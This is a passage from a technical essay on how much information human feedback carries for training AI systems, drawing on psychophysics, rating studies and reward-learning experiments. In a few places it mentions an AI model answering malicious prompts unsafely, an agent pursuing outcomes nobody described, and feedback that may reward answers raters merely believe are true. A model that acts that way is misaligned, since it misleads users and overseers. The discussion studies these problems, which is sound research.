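|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.998 |
| Seven of the ten requirements, every time | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
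| All ten on 70% of prompts, none on the rest | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

In the second row, every prompt leaves eight candidate intents. Cao's theorem still applies if M counts only those eight, because the list of intents in his set-up can change with the context. In the third row, the learner is always right on most prompts and almost always wrong on the others.

Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, helps the learner interpret the context. For example, a learner has to know something about nurses and doses to infer from a nurse's question about a dose that accuracy matters more than charm. Feedback then has to select among the remaining possibilities. If there are good questions to ask, the amount of feedback needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Even after pretraining, singling out one of a million behaviors takes about 20 bits, which requires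 at least 168 labels that are right 70% of the time.

The saving also depends on asking about what is still unknown, because labels on requirements already known add no information. If the hospital's developers know which three of the ten requirements are still open, 31 labels on each (93 in all) will identify the whole style 97% of the time.

Pretraining also weakens the argument from millions of bits. Marklund and colleagues' theorem limits the total information about the true reward in the proxy, whether it comes from labels or from text people wrote for other reasons. A model that has read thousands of accounts of blackouts doesn't need a separate label for each blackout. The rewards of different outcomes are also not independent for such a model, so the theorem's basic form doesn't apply.

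A language model can learn to handle ordinary requests from little data. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, without any preference labels. People judged its answers to be at least as good as those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on 43% of test prompts. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it style and format. The examples contained about 750,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or a few megabytes of text. That is an upper limit on the information they supplied about what people want, since much of the text was about other things.

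### Rare requests and unusual people

The same experiment gave a weaker result on harmful requests. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples concerned safety, and the model responded unsafely to four of ten test prompts with malicious intent. Ten prompts are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but the result shows that examples can teach a model to answer ordinary questions well without teaching it when to refuse.

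Such cases barely affect average error. If a dangerous request makes up one prompt in a million, getting it wrong every time adds at most 0.000001 to the risk, so R(D) can be almost the same whether or not the learner handles it correctly. A random sample of 100,000 prompts also has a 90% chance of not containing the request. Nayebi argues more generally that finite samples cover rare, high-loss states too thinly, and recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where safety matters most.

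A capable agent can also make rare situations common. A model may accurately predict what people want in the situations they write about, while the agent searches for outcomes nobody has described. Success on typical requests therefore doesn't resolve Marklund and colleagues' concern, even if they overestimate the bits required.

A learner's knowledge of other people can be a disadvantage for a person with unusual wishes. Suppose one user in a thousand wants something different from everyone else, and nothing in the context reveals who it is. The learner's uncertainty is small on average, at 0.011 bits per user, but the learner starts with odds of 999 to 1 against the unusual wish. If labels are right 70% of the time, the unusual user needs nine more labels for their wish than against it before the learner rates it as more likely, which takes more than twenty labels on average. If the learner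 had started with even odds, a lead of one label would be enough.

Feedback can fail to convey even one bit of a person's intent. Suppose a pretrained model has two candidate goals left, to give true answers or to give answers that raters believe are true. Choosing between them takes at most one bit. But the two goals lead to different answers only on questions where raters hold a false belief, and on those questions the labels favor what raters believe.

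## Laboratory evidence on human judgment

Cao's suggestion that judgment is usually the tighter stage isn't based on measurements of raters. Psychologists have measured human limits in bits since the early 1950s, when they began to treat people as channels in Shannon's sense. Their participants named tones, pressed keys or memorized cards. The experimenters knew the correct answer in each task, so they could calculate how much information got through, but having a correct answer also makes these tasks very different from deciding which of two essays is better.

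### How many categories people can tell apart

In an absolute-judgment experiment, a person hears or sees one stimulus at a time and says which member of a known set it was. Irwin Pollack, for example, played tones of different pitch and asked listeners to identify them. The experimenter counts how often each response follows each stimulus and uses these counts to calculate the mutual information between stimulus and response.

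If four tones are equally common and the listener never errs, each response carries 2 bits. If there are eight equally common tones, but the listener can only tell which of four neighbouring pairs a tone belongs to, each response reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 1. It still carries 2 bits, and the extra bit in the input is lost.

Pollack's results followed this pattern. Listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. As the number of tones rose from 2 to 14, the information in the input rose from 1 to 3.8 bits, while the information in the responses levelled off at about 2.5 bits. That is as much as a listener would convey by identifying about six tones perfectly. The psychologist George Miller collected results of this kind in 1956:

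| What people judged | Capacity (bits) | Equivalent number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness of a solution | 1.9 | 4 |
| Loudness of a tone | 2.3 | 5 |
| Pitch of a tone | 2.5 | 6 |
| Position of a pointer on a line | 3.25 | 10 |
| Position of a dot in a square | 4.6 | 24 |
| Six attributes of a sound at once | 7.2 | 150 |

*Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception*, a later discussion of this research, gives an average of about 2.5 bits across many studies and notes that opinions differ on how successful the approach was. Exceptions include people with absolute pitch, who can identify 50 or 60 tones.

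The limit seems to come from how many categories listeners can hold steady in memory, and the sharpness of their hearing doesn't explain it. When Pollack widened the range of pitches by a factor of about 20, the tones should have become much easier to tell apart, but the capacity hardly changed. Listeners who can identify five high tones in one session and five low tones in another can't identify all ten in a single session. People can hear much finer differences between two tones played one after the other, which is one reason to ask raters for comparisons instead of ratings.

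Two further results bear on Cao's stages. Harold Hake and Wendell Garner asked people where a pointer stood between two marks. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, while others could use only the positions that actually occurred. The capacity was about 3.25 bits either way, so adding response options didn't help once there were enough. This is fairly direct evidence that the limit was in judgment rather than expression. Extra viewing time didn't help much either. Lengthening the display from a fortieth of a second to 5 seconds raised the capacity for judging a line's direction from 2.8 to 3.3 bits, and for judging an area from 2.6 to 2.7 bits.

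People convey more when a stimulus varies in several ways, though less than the sum of what they can convey about each attribute alone. Pollack and a colleague varied six attributes of a sound, each with five possible values, which gives 15,625 sounds, or 13.9 bits. Listeners rated each attribute separately and conveyed 7.2 bits in total. That is about 1.2 bits per attribute, whereas a single attribute such as pitch could carry 2.5 bits by itself. A written answer also varies in many ways, so a person's judgment of one may well contain more than 2.5 bits. But the listeners gave six ratings per sound, and a single verdict would have lost most of the information they conveyed.

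### Ten bits per second

A second group of experiments measures speed. In 1952 William Hick timed people as they picked the right response from a varying number of options, N. The time they took grew in a straight line with the logarithm of that number:

time = a + b · log₂ N.

Each doubling of the options adds the same delay, b. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* notes that this implies a constant rate of information however difficult the choice. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the rate at about 5 bits per second, which makes b about a fifth of a second. In 1953, Ray Hyman extended the result to options that aren't equally likely by replacing log₂ N with entropy. If one of two options comes up nine times in ten, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and the average delay is less than half what it is with even odds. *Information-Theoretic Neural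 Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* reproduces the straight line in a simulation of people as channels, which supports Hick's interpretation in principle.

Hick's participants already knew the right response to every signal and needed time only to select it, so these results do not show that a rater learns 5 bits per second about the quality of an answer.

Zheng and Meister gathered measurements from many other activities and concluded that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second. They estimate how many different things a person could do in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine,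 that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which gives the same rate because log₂ 1,000 is about 10.

To test whether the fingers are what slows people down, Zheng and Meister looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it:

| Activity | Information taken in | Time | Rate (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 s | 11.8 |
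| Memorizing the order of a deck of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 s | 17.7 |
| Memorizing a string of ones and zeros | 1,467 bits | 5 min | 4.9 |

These records were set by champions, and the typing figure also describes an expert. The New York Times (2024) reports that the typing data came from 168,000 volunteers, who averaged 51 words a minute, or only about 4 bits per second by the same calculation. Some of the figures that Zheng and Meister list are well above 10 bits per second, including 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. Zheng and Meister use 10 bits per second as an order-of-magnitude estimate. They compare it with the roughly 1.6 billion bits per second that the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit, and a factor of three or four makes no difference to that comparison.

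The main published objection is that the estimate leaves out unconscious signals. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble would give a "vastly higher bit rate". In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". But Sauerbrei accepted the argument for conscious tasks and memories, and judging an AI system's answers is a conscious task.

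Zheng and Meister also argue that people who feel they take in far more than 10 bits from a single glance are under an illusion. Vision is sharp only near the center of gaze, but the rest of the scene seems sharp too because people find detail wherever they look. They discuss one report of a much higher rate, which nobody appears to have confirmed, about a woman who seemed to memorize a pattern of 10,000 random dots in two minutes. That would take roughly 100 bits per second.

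A more important limitation for feedback is that the rate depends on which differences count in the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain–computer interfaces, explains that pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing to a typist's rate, because the text stays the same. The paper also suggests that working out what to express next may be slower than expressing it. A rater, unlike a typist copying a manuscript, has to form an opinion first.

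Even if the figure of 10 bits per second is correct, it doesn't show that judgment limits the information in a one-bit label. At that rate, 600 bits could pass through a person in one minute. Judgment is a tighter limit than the label only if almost all of those bits concern something other than which answer the person wants.

### What people leave out

Measurements of capacity don't show which information people drop. Mark Ho and colleagues (2022) studied this in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, using mazes on a computer screen. In their model, a person plans with a simplified version of the maze that contains only some of the obstacles. The value of a simplification is

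value = quality of the plan it leads to − cost of the obstacles kept in mind.

Suppose a planner loses 1 point for each obstacle it keeps in mind. Forgetting a wall across the direct route would lead to a detour that loses 6 points, so the wall is worth remembering. A block in a far corner doesn't affect the route, so leaving it out saves 1 point. Broadly in line with the model, participants later reported being more aware of the obstacles that a good planner would include.

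A later study, *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, used the same kind of maze with seven obstacles. In some experiments the maze stayed visible while participants moved through it, and in others it disappeared before they started moving, so they had to plan in advance. They then reported how aware they had been of each obstacle. The study concludes that spatial attention helps shape these representations, so an obstacle's location matters as well as whether it is useful to know about. Both studies rely on people's reports of their own awareness, which may partly reflect what they remember a few seconds later.

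If raters read this way, what they overlook depends on why they are reading. A rater who wants to know which of two programs is easier to follow may never notice that one has a security hole. Asking that rater about security afterwards wouldn't recover the information, because they never took it in. Other raters with the same instructions would tend to miss the same things, so this loss differs from random error.

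In *Rate–distortion theory and human perception*, Chris Sims (2016) gives a more general account of such losses. He treats perception as a channel that minimizes errors, weighted by how much they matter, with the bits available. On this view, a person who confuses neighbouring tones is using a limited channel well, because confusing distant tones would matter more. Researchers can also use Sims's approach to infer from people's errors how much weight they seem to give each kind of error.

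The theory predicts which attributes get attention when there are several. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026) describes the standard result for independent, normally distributed attributes. The best channel gives no bits to any attribute whose variance is below a certain level, w, and gives ½ log₂(v/w) bits to each remaining attribute with variance v. Suppose three qualities of an answer have variances of 16, 4 and 1, measured by how much they matter to the reader. A reader with 2 bits uses 1.5 on the first quality, 0.5 on the second and none on the third, which would still get none if the reader had 3 bits.

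So a rater with limited attention may sensibly ignore a quality that rarely differs between answers. If nearly all the answers are factually correct, checking facts is a poor use of that attention on average, though it would matter a great deal for the few that are wrong.

### Accuracy when the stakes change

So far we have treated capacity as a fixed property of a person. Under rational inattention, the theory behind Xing's choice rule, people instead decide how much information to acquire, and each bit takes effort. Bhandari shows that the two descriptions are equivalent for a single decision, because for any fixed limit, some amount of effort per bit produces the same choices. Their predictions differ when the stakes change, since a person who always uses a fixed number of bits is equally accurate whatever the reward, while a person who weighs the effort of each bit looks more carefully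 when there is more to gain.

Suppose one of two answers is right, with even odds, and a correct choice earns a reward of x. At a constant price κ per nat, the rule sets the log-odds of a correct choice at x/κ, so doubling the reward should double the log-odds. A person who is right 60% of the time for $1 should be right 69% of the time for $2 and 84% for $4. The information in each choice would rise from 0.03 to 0.11 to 0.35 bits, a twelvefold increase for the same person on the same task.

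In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh (2023) showed people a screen of red and blue dots, asked them to judge the mixture of colors, and varied the reward for a correct answer. Accuracy generally rose with the reward, which contradicts the idea that people have a fixed capacity for taking in information. But it rose less than a model with constant effort per bit of information predicts, so additional information seems to take more effort as people acquire more of it.

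This is good evidence that attention responds to incentives, but it also makes a rater's capacity harder to measure. Cognitive capacity in Cao's sense describes a person at their best, while an experiment with low pay measures only the effort people find worth making at that rate, which may be much less. It is less certain that better pay would also improve judgments of long answers. Anyone can count dots by taking more time, but more effort may not help a rater who doesn't know the subject.

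### Preferences that form during judgment

In all of these experiments, the correct answer exists before the participant responds. Cao's model also treats a person's intent, U, as something that exists before the feedback, which conveys it more or less accurately. Research on preferences gives some reason to doubt this assumption.

In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. For instance, a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90 are both worth $9 on average. Many people chose the safer bet when asked to pick one, but put a higher price on the riskier bet. The reversals were mostly in this direction, whereas random error would have produced them in both.

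One explanation is that people have no settled preference between such bets and work one out when asked, using whichever features the question brings to mind. A question about price draws attention to the dollar amounts, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. Another explanation is that people have a stable preference, but naming a price distorts how they express it. In Cao's terms, the problem would then be in the articulation stage, and U would be intact. The reversals alone can't show which explanation is right. But they do show that it is hard to separate judgment from expression by comparing two response formats, because changing the format may also change the judgment.

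Shreya Shankar and colleagues (2024) report a similar effect with AI outputs in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched practitioners grade examples while using a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's answers. People needed criteria to grade the answers, but grading also changed their criteria. Some added a requirement after seeing an unexpected kind of failure, and others reinterpreted a requirement once they saw what the model tended to produce. The study was small and qualitative, so it shows that such changes happen but not how common they are.

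If judging partly creates the intent, U could mean at least two things. It could be what the person wanted before seeing any answers, but then feedback that reflects a newly discovered requirement would count as error, even if the person would defend it as an improvement. Or U could be what the person wants after considering the answers. This seems closer to what developers hope to learn, but U then depends on which answers they chose to show.

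Cao's central inequality still holds under the second definition. It requires that feedback add no information about the intent once the judgment and context are known, and this condition doesn't depend on whether the intent produced the judgment or the judgment produced the intent. But the distribution of intents changes with the context, so a capacity measured with one set of answers may not apply to another. The error floor also needs the correction for side information, because the answers shown now help determine the intent.

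Changing criteria cause a further problem when a learner combines labels collected over time. Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of answers, each with one short and one long answer. They prefer the short answers for the first 50 pairs, then notice that these leave out important warnings and start to prefer the long ones. Their labels match their current preference 80% of the time. A learner that pools all the labels finds an even split and infers no preference. Each label still carries 0.278 bits of information about what the rater wanted at that moment, and a learner that knows when the change happened can use the last 50 to infer the current preference.

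Developers could look for such changes by asking raters to judge some early pairs again at the end. Random errors would produce revisions in both directions, whereas a new criterion would produce revisions mostly in one direction.

### From tones to long answers

In an absolute-judgment experiment, the observer who receives the response doesn't know which tone the listener heard, whereas in preference training the learner can read the same answers as the rater. The learner doesn't know what the person wants, and Cao's I(U;Y | S) measures only information about that. A listener who names a tone conveys information about the stimulus, but in preference training the stimulus would be part of the context, S. The 2.5 bits found in the tone experiments therefore don't measure cognitive capacity in Cao's sense, even for very simple answers.

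The two quantities are closer when a person wants something they have to detect, such as a proof without mistakes. Limited perception then directly limits judgment. But reading speed is a poor guide to how well someone detects mistakes. A 500-word proof contains about 2,500 bits at 1 bit per character, and at Zheng and Meister's reading rates a person reads it in 56 to 89 seconds. If they then judge its validity correctly only 60% of the time, and valid and invalid proofs are equally common, their judgment carries 0.029 bits about validity. Someone who knows a quick test for that kind of mistake might get nearly a full bit in less time.

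Averages can also hide the cases that matter. *Information Theory and Cognition*, a review, notes that Shannon warned against applying his theory too freely outside engineering. It explains that the theory deals with whole collections of messages, while psychologists usually care about particular ones. If raters are always right on half the pairs and can only guess on the rest, their judgments carry 0.5 bits on average but none on the pairs they guess on. Measuring raters' capacity to judge long AI answers would require experiments on such answers, with mistakes that the experimenters had planted or verified, and separate results for the kinds of mistake that raters tend to miss.

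## How much different kinds of answer can express

An answer chosen from N options can carry at most log₂ N bits. It carries that much only if the rater chooses all N options equally often and never errs.

| Kind of answer | Possible answers | Ceiling (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | 2 | 1 |
| Five-point rating | 5 | 2.32 |
| Ten-point rating | 10 | 3.32 |
| Ranking of four | 24 | 4.58 |
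| Ranking of nine | 362,880 | 18.5 |

Real answers carry less information than their format allows. If raters give four points out of five 60% of the time and each other score 10% of the time, the entropy of a rating is 1.77 bits, compared with 2.32 bits if all five scores were equally likely. Errors reduce the information further.

Developers usually break rankings into pairs, which makes the rankings look more informative than they are. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise labels, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Six separate labels could carry six bits, but a ranking of four can carry at most 4.58 bits. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, so only 24 of the 64 possible sets of six labels can occur.

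The pairwise labels from one ranking also share their errors. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be the best or the worst of four, and a rater misjudges it 30% of the time and so puts it at the wrong end of the ranking. If the rater puts it last, three labels count against it. A learner that treats them as independent multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 three times and assigns a 93% probability to the answer being bad, although the three labels rest on a single judgment that is right 70% of the time. InstructGPT's developers, who had raters rank four to nine answers at a time, found that their reward model overfitted when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so they trained on all the pairs from a ranking together.

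### Bits per rating

Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, estimated how much a rating says about a person's taste in films. Nobody can observe taste directly, so they looked at people who had rated the same item twice. If both ratings depend only on the same unchanged preference, with independent errors, the data processing inequality gives

I(first rating; second rating) ≤ I(rating; preference).

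The left side of the inequality can be measured, and it sets a minimum for the right side. Calculations using data from an earlier study gave 0.423 bits for a two-point scale, 0.825 for six points and 0.813 for ten. The information nearly doubled between two points and six but did not increase between six and ten, which fits the laboratory finding that people can tell only a few categories apart.

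Finer scales also take longer to use. Kluver and colleagues combined these figures with timings from another study and estimated 0.108 bits per second for a two-point scale and 0.188 for a ten-point scale. The finer scale therefore conveyed more even per second of the rater's time, at least for films, which people had already watched before the timing began.

The estimates could be too low, because two noisy ratings carry less information about each other than each carries about the preference. If two ratings on a two-point scale each err 10% of the time, each carries 0.531 bits about the preference, but they carry only 0.320 bits about each other. The estimates could also be too high, because people may remember their first rating and repeat it. The measure also doesn't condition on the film, so it counts agreement about films that nearly everyone likes, which a learner could have predicted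 from the title.

### Feedback as a choice among options

The number of possible answers limits how much feedback can carry, but what a particular answer means depends on what else the person could have done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, build a general model of feedback on this idea. The person picks an option c from a set O, and a "grounding" function ψ translates each option into robot behavior. They choose according to

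P(c | r, O) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))), summing over all c′ in O.

Here r is the reward the person has in mind, and β measures how reliably they choose better options. If O contains two answers and β is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. In a demonstration, O contains everything the person could have shown. When someone switches a robot off, O contains "off" and "do nothing", and ψ maps "off" to the robot staying where it is.

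Jeon and colleagues illustrate the model with a robot and a rug. In a similar case, suppose the learner knows that the person loses 2 points if the robot crosses the rug. It doesn't know whether the person also gains 2 points if the robot reaches the other side of the room, or doesn't care whether it gets there. The two possibilities are equally likely at first, and β is 1.

| What the person does | Options the learner assumes | Chance if they want it to arrive | Chance if they don't care | Belief that they want it to arrive |
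|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the path around the rug | The paths around and across | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| Demonstrates the path around the rug | Both paths, or staying put | 79% | 47% | 63% |
| Switches the robot off before it reaches the rug | Off, or let it continue | 50% | 88% | 36% |
| Switches the robot off before it reaches the rug | Off, let it continue, or redirect it around the rug | 11% | 47% | 19% |

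The comparison gives no information about whether the person wants the robot to reach the other side, because both paths lead there. A demonstration of the same path is evidence that they do, since they could have kept the robot still. But a demonstration in this example carries only 0.12 bits about that question on average, although a choice among three options can carry up to 1.58 bits.

Switching the robot off suggests that the person doesn't care whether it arrives, and the evidence is stronger if they could have redirected it instead. Jeon and colleagues call the choice of feedback type "meta-choice" and propose that robots learn from it too.

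The learner usually has to guess the option set, and it can guess wrong. If the person in the second row thought they had to send the robot across the room, their demonstration gives the learner no more information than the comparison did, and the learner has no reason to raise its belief to 63%. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk. A comparison avoids it by showing both options.

The model also corrects some literal readings. A robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a learner according to how it performs relative to their expectations. A thumbs-down may therefore mean "worse than I expected" rather than "bad", and a learner that treats it as an absolute score would underrate systems that people expect a lot from.

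### Speech and vocabulary

Comments can carry far more information than any rating scale. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found that the 17 languages they studied convey information at similar rates, averaging about 39 bits per second. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a release from the French research organization CNRS, explains that this rate is the number of syllables per second multiplied by the information in each. A syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits, depending on the language, and speakers of languages with more information per syllable speak fewer syllables per second.

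Those bits measure how hard it is to guess the next syllable. Most of them have nothing to do with which answer the speaker prefers. For a comment Y,

h(Y | S) = I(U;Y | S) + h(Y | U,S).

The last term is the uncertainty about the comment that would remain if the learner knew the person's intent, including whether the person says "too long" or "it rambles". A ten-second comment contains about 390 bits at the average rate. If it identifies one of ten kinds of fault in one of fifty sentences, and all 500 combinations were equally likely beforehand, it conveys about 9 bits, a little over 2% of the total.

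Even at nine bits, a comment carries far more than a label can. It can also distinguish intents that a label merges, such as wanting short answers and wanting correct ones.

How much a comment conveys also depends on the words available. Researchers have studied this most closely for colors, where people can see far more shades than they have names for. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, treat a vocabulary as a form of compression. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) sets out the framework. A speaker has a color X in mind as a slightly blurred mental representation M and names it with a word W. An efficient vocabulary minimizes

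I(M;W) − λ · I(W;X).

The first term is the complexity of the vocabulary, and the second rewards words that give the listener more information about the color. λ sets the weight given to accuracy. Suppose there are 256 equally common shades and eight words that each cover 32 of them. Each word then conveys 3 of the 8 bits needed to identify a shade. With sixteen equally broad words, each would convey one more bit, but speakers would have to maintain twice as many categories.

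Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the color vocabularies of human languages come close to the best possible trade-off, and that differences in λ explain much of the variation between languages. The limit also applies beyond human brains. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play a color-discrimination game and obtained similar vocabularies. The result depended on the networks communicating in discrete symbols.

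In Cao's terms, I(M;W) is the information that passes through the articulation stage, I(H;Y). But efficiency here is an average over the things people usually need to talk about. A rater may notice that an answer is subtly evasive and have only the word "unhelpful" to describe it, which also covers many other faults. A rater who takes the time can solve this with more words, as when someone describes a shade as "the green of a wine bottle". Nobody has shown that words for the faults of AI answers are as efficient as words for colors.

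### Formats compared on the same task

Jeon and colleagues compared demonstrations with comparisons in a simulation. The learner could ask ten questions to find the weights of three color features in 25-by-25 grid worlds. They tested the inferred weights in four new worlds and averaged the results over 50 sets of true weights. Demonstrations were the most useful early on, but their value soon leveled off. Comparisons worked more slowly but eventually gave a more precise estimate. A learner that could choose between the two at each step did better than one given only demonstrations, and needed fewer steps than one given only comparisons.

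*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the constraints from comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than those from demonstrations or corrections, even though a single comparison yields only one inequality. If a person demonstrates the best of 1,000 possible paths, the learner obtains 999 inequalities at once, since the chosen path must be at least as good as each of the others. But a demonstration only ranks its path against others from the same starting point, while a comparison can pair any two paths. The result assumes that the learner gets consistent answers to all the comparisons, so it is of little help in deciding which format is better for a rater with limited time.

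Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, ran a broader test on six formats in ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and highway driving. They generated all the feedback by computer from a known reward function:

- ratings from 1 to 10 and comparisons of short stretches of behavior
- demonstrations and corrections taken from expert agents
- "descriptions", which give a score to a group of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between two such groups.

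Metz and colleagues trained a reward model on each format, using datasets of 10,000 items each, then trained agents on the reward models. Other formats matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. The two descriptive formats generally did best, but demonstrations did best in one swimming task, and in some environments every format fell well short of the true reward function. When the researchers added errors, the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons deteriorated more than those trained on descriptions.

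The results are a reason to doubt that comparisons are the best format, but they don't establish which format to use with people. Each simulated description gave the precise average true reward of a group of situations, and no person could supply 10,000 of those. The datasets also contained equal numbers of items, although a person may need minutes to give a demonstration and only seconds to make a comparison. None of the descriptions was written text, so the experiment didn't test how well a reward model could learn from written comments.

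The study shows that a feedback format shouldn't be judged only by how closely the learned rewards match the true ones. In the environment with a humanoid robot, reward models trained on demonstrations correlated poorly with the true reward, yet agents trained with those models performed almost as well as the experts. In another environment, the correlation was high but the agents did poorly. Averaging the reward models from all six formats worked as well as the best single format in one environment, but no better than the average format in another.

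### How response time reveals strength of preference

Raters also send signals unintentionally. A person who strongly prefers one answer usually chooses faster. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), experiments have found that people infer the strength of others' preferences from their response times, even while bargaining with them.

Psychologists explain the link with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it is strong enough to settle the choice. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a simple version. The evidence starts at zero and after time t stands at

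v · t + B(t),

where v is the difference in value between the two answers and B(t) is random movement that averages zero. The person chooses one answer if the evidence reaches ½ and the other if it reaches −½. The probability of choosing the better answer is then σ(v), exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the average response time is

tanh(v/2) / (2v), or ¼ when v is 0.

People take 24% less time to choose between two answers when the gap between them is 2 (in arbitrary units) than when they are tied, and 52% less when the gap is 4. Response time is most useful for large gaps, where the labels barely change. When the gap grows from 4 to 8, the share of people who choose the better answer rises only from 98% to almost 100%, but the average time falls by nearly half.

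Dividing the average end point of the evidence (½ or −½ on each answer) by the average response time gives exactly v. With a gap of 2, the average end point is 0.381 and the average time is 0.190. *In-Context Reward Adaptation* uses this relationship for models that must adapt to a new type of rater from a few examples in the prompt. It proves that labels alone aren't enough to do this for every possible type of rater, and that adding response times removes this limitation, provided that raters follow the assumed model of how people answer.

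Response times can also correct a majority vote among people who differ in how much they care. Suppose 40% of raters favor answer A by 4 points, and 60% favor B by 2. A gets only 46% of the labels, although raters favor it by 0.4 points on average. The raters who favor A take about a third less time on average, which shows that they care more. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) assumes this kind of population, in which each rater follows a drift-diffusion process with their own drift.

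For ordinary reward models, *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) develops a training loss that uses both choices and response times, designed so that small errors in the model of response times don't bias the learned rewards. The paper also cites earlier work on simpler, linear problems, where a learner that used response times needed much less data than one that used only choices.

All this depends on measuring how long the rater takes to decide, excluding the time spent reading. *Response Time Enhances Alignment* mentions an extended model that accounts separately for the time spent processing the options. That time is short and fairly constant when the options are two bars on a screen, but with two long answers it may be most of the total, and it varies with their length, the rater's reading speed and any interruptions.

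Response time doesn't automatically solve the problem of hidden differences either. If low attention slows the drift, a large gap that raters barely notice and a small gap that they see clearly can produce the same drift rate v, so the choices and response times have the same distribution in both cases. Response times can distinguish a clear preference from a rater's caution, because a cautious rater waits for more evidence and therefore takes longer and errs less.

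### Xing's study of response times and gaze

Xing measured these signals in an existing dataset where the right answer was known. Twenty-five participants made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, trying to pick the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the difference in quality, from −3 to 3, and recorded each choice, how long it took and where the participant looked.

A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, largely because the experiment was designed so that the better bar was equally often the first or the second, whatever the size. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, with the average falling from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. At that rate, it would take at least 29 response times to supply one bit.

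Xing concludes that response time is a measurement separate from the label, and that developers need it to tell a near-tie from a large difference that raters failed to detect. The data support the first claim better than the second. The larger differences in this task were also easier to see, so the dataset can't show whether response times would reveal a large difference that raters missed.

When two bars differed by one step in quality, the least sensitive participant chose the better one 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94% (changes in log-odds of 0.45 and 2.70). Xing treats this as direct evidence that the attention multiplier varies between people, though the difference may reflect eyesight or effort as much as attention.

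For the same difference in quality, one extra second looking at a bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as a full step in quality. This resembles the default leaning in Xing's choice rule, but the direction of causation is unclear because people may look longer at the bar they are about to choose.

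## What collected preference data show

Developers who collect preference labels rarely know what each rater wanted, so they can't count the rater's mistakes. They usually measure agreement, by giving two people the same pairs of answers and recording how often they choose the same one. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

### Agreement rates

Raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons between summaries, excluding cases where someone was indifferent. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85%. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the training-data labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had not taken a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

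Anthropic found a lower agreement rate, about 63%, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). That figure measures how often crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on about 320 samples, not how often members of either group agreed with each other.

Recent agreement rates are no higher on average than earlier ones, although the tasks differ too much to establish a trend. *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, reports 70% agreement on which answer is more helpful and 86% on which is less harmful. In *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations and agreed only 71% of the time, despite spending an average of 109 minutes on a first grading. *HREF* (2024) compares each of four annotators with the other three and finds 67.0% agreement. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports only 56.0% agreement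 on the persuasiveness of arguments.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days and favored the same answer 68.0% of the time. They repeated 73.9% of the choices in which they had called one answer "much better" and 58.6% of those in which they had called it "slightly better".

Many datasets report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

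κ = (A − A₀)/(1 − A₀),

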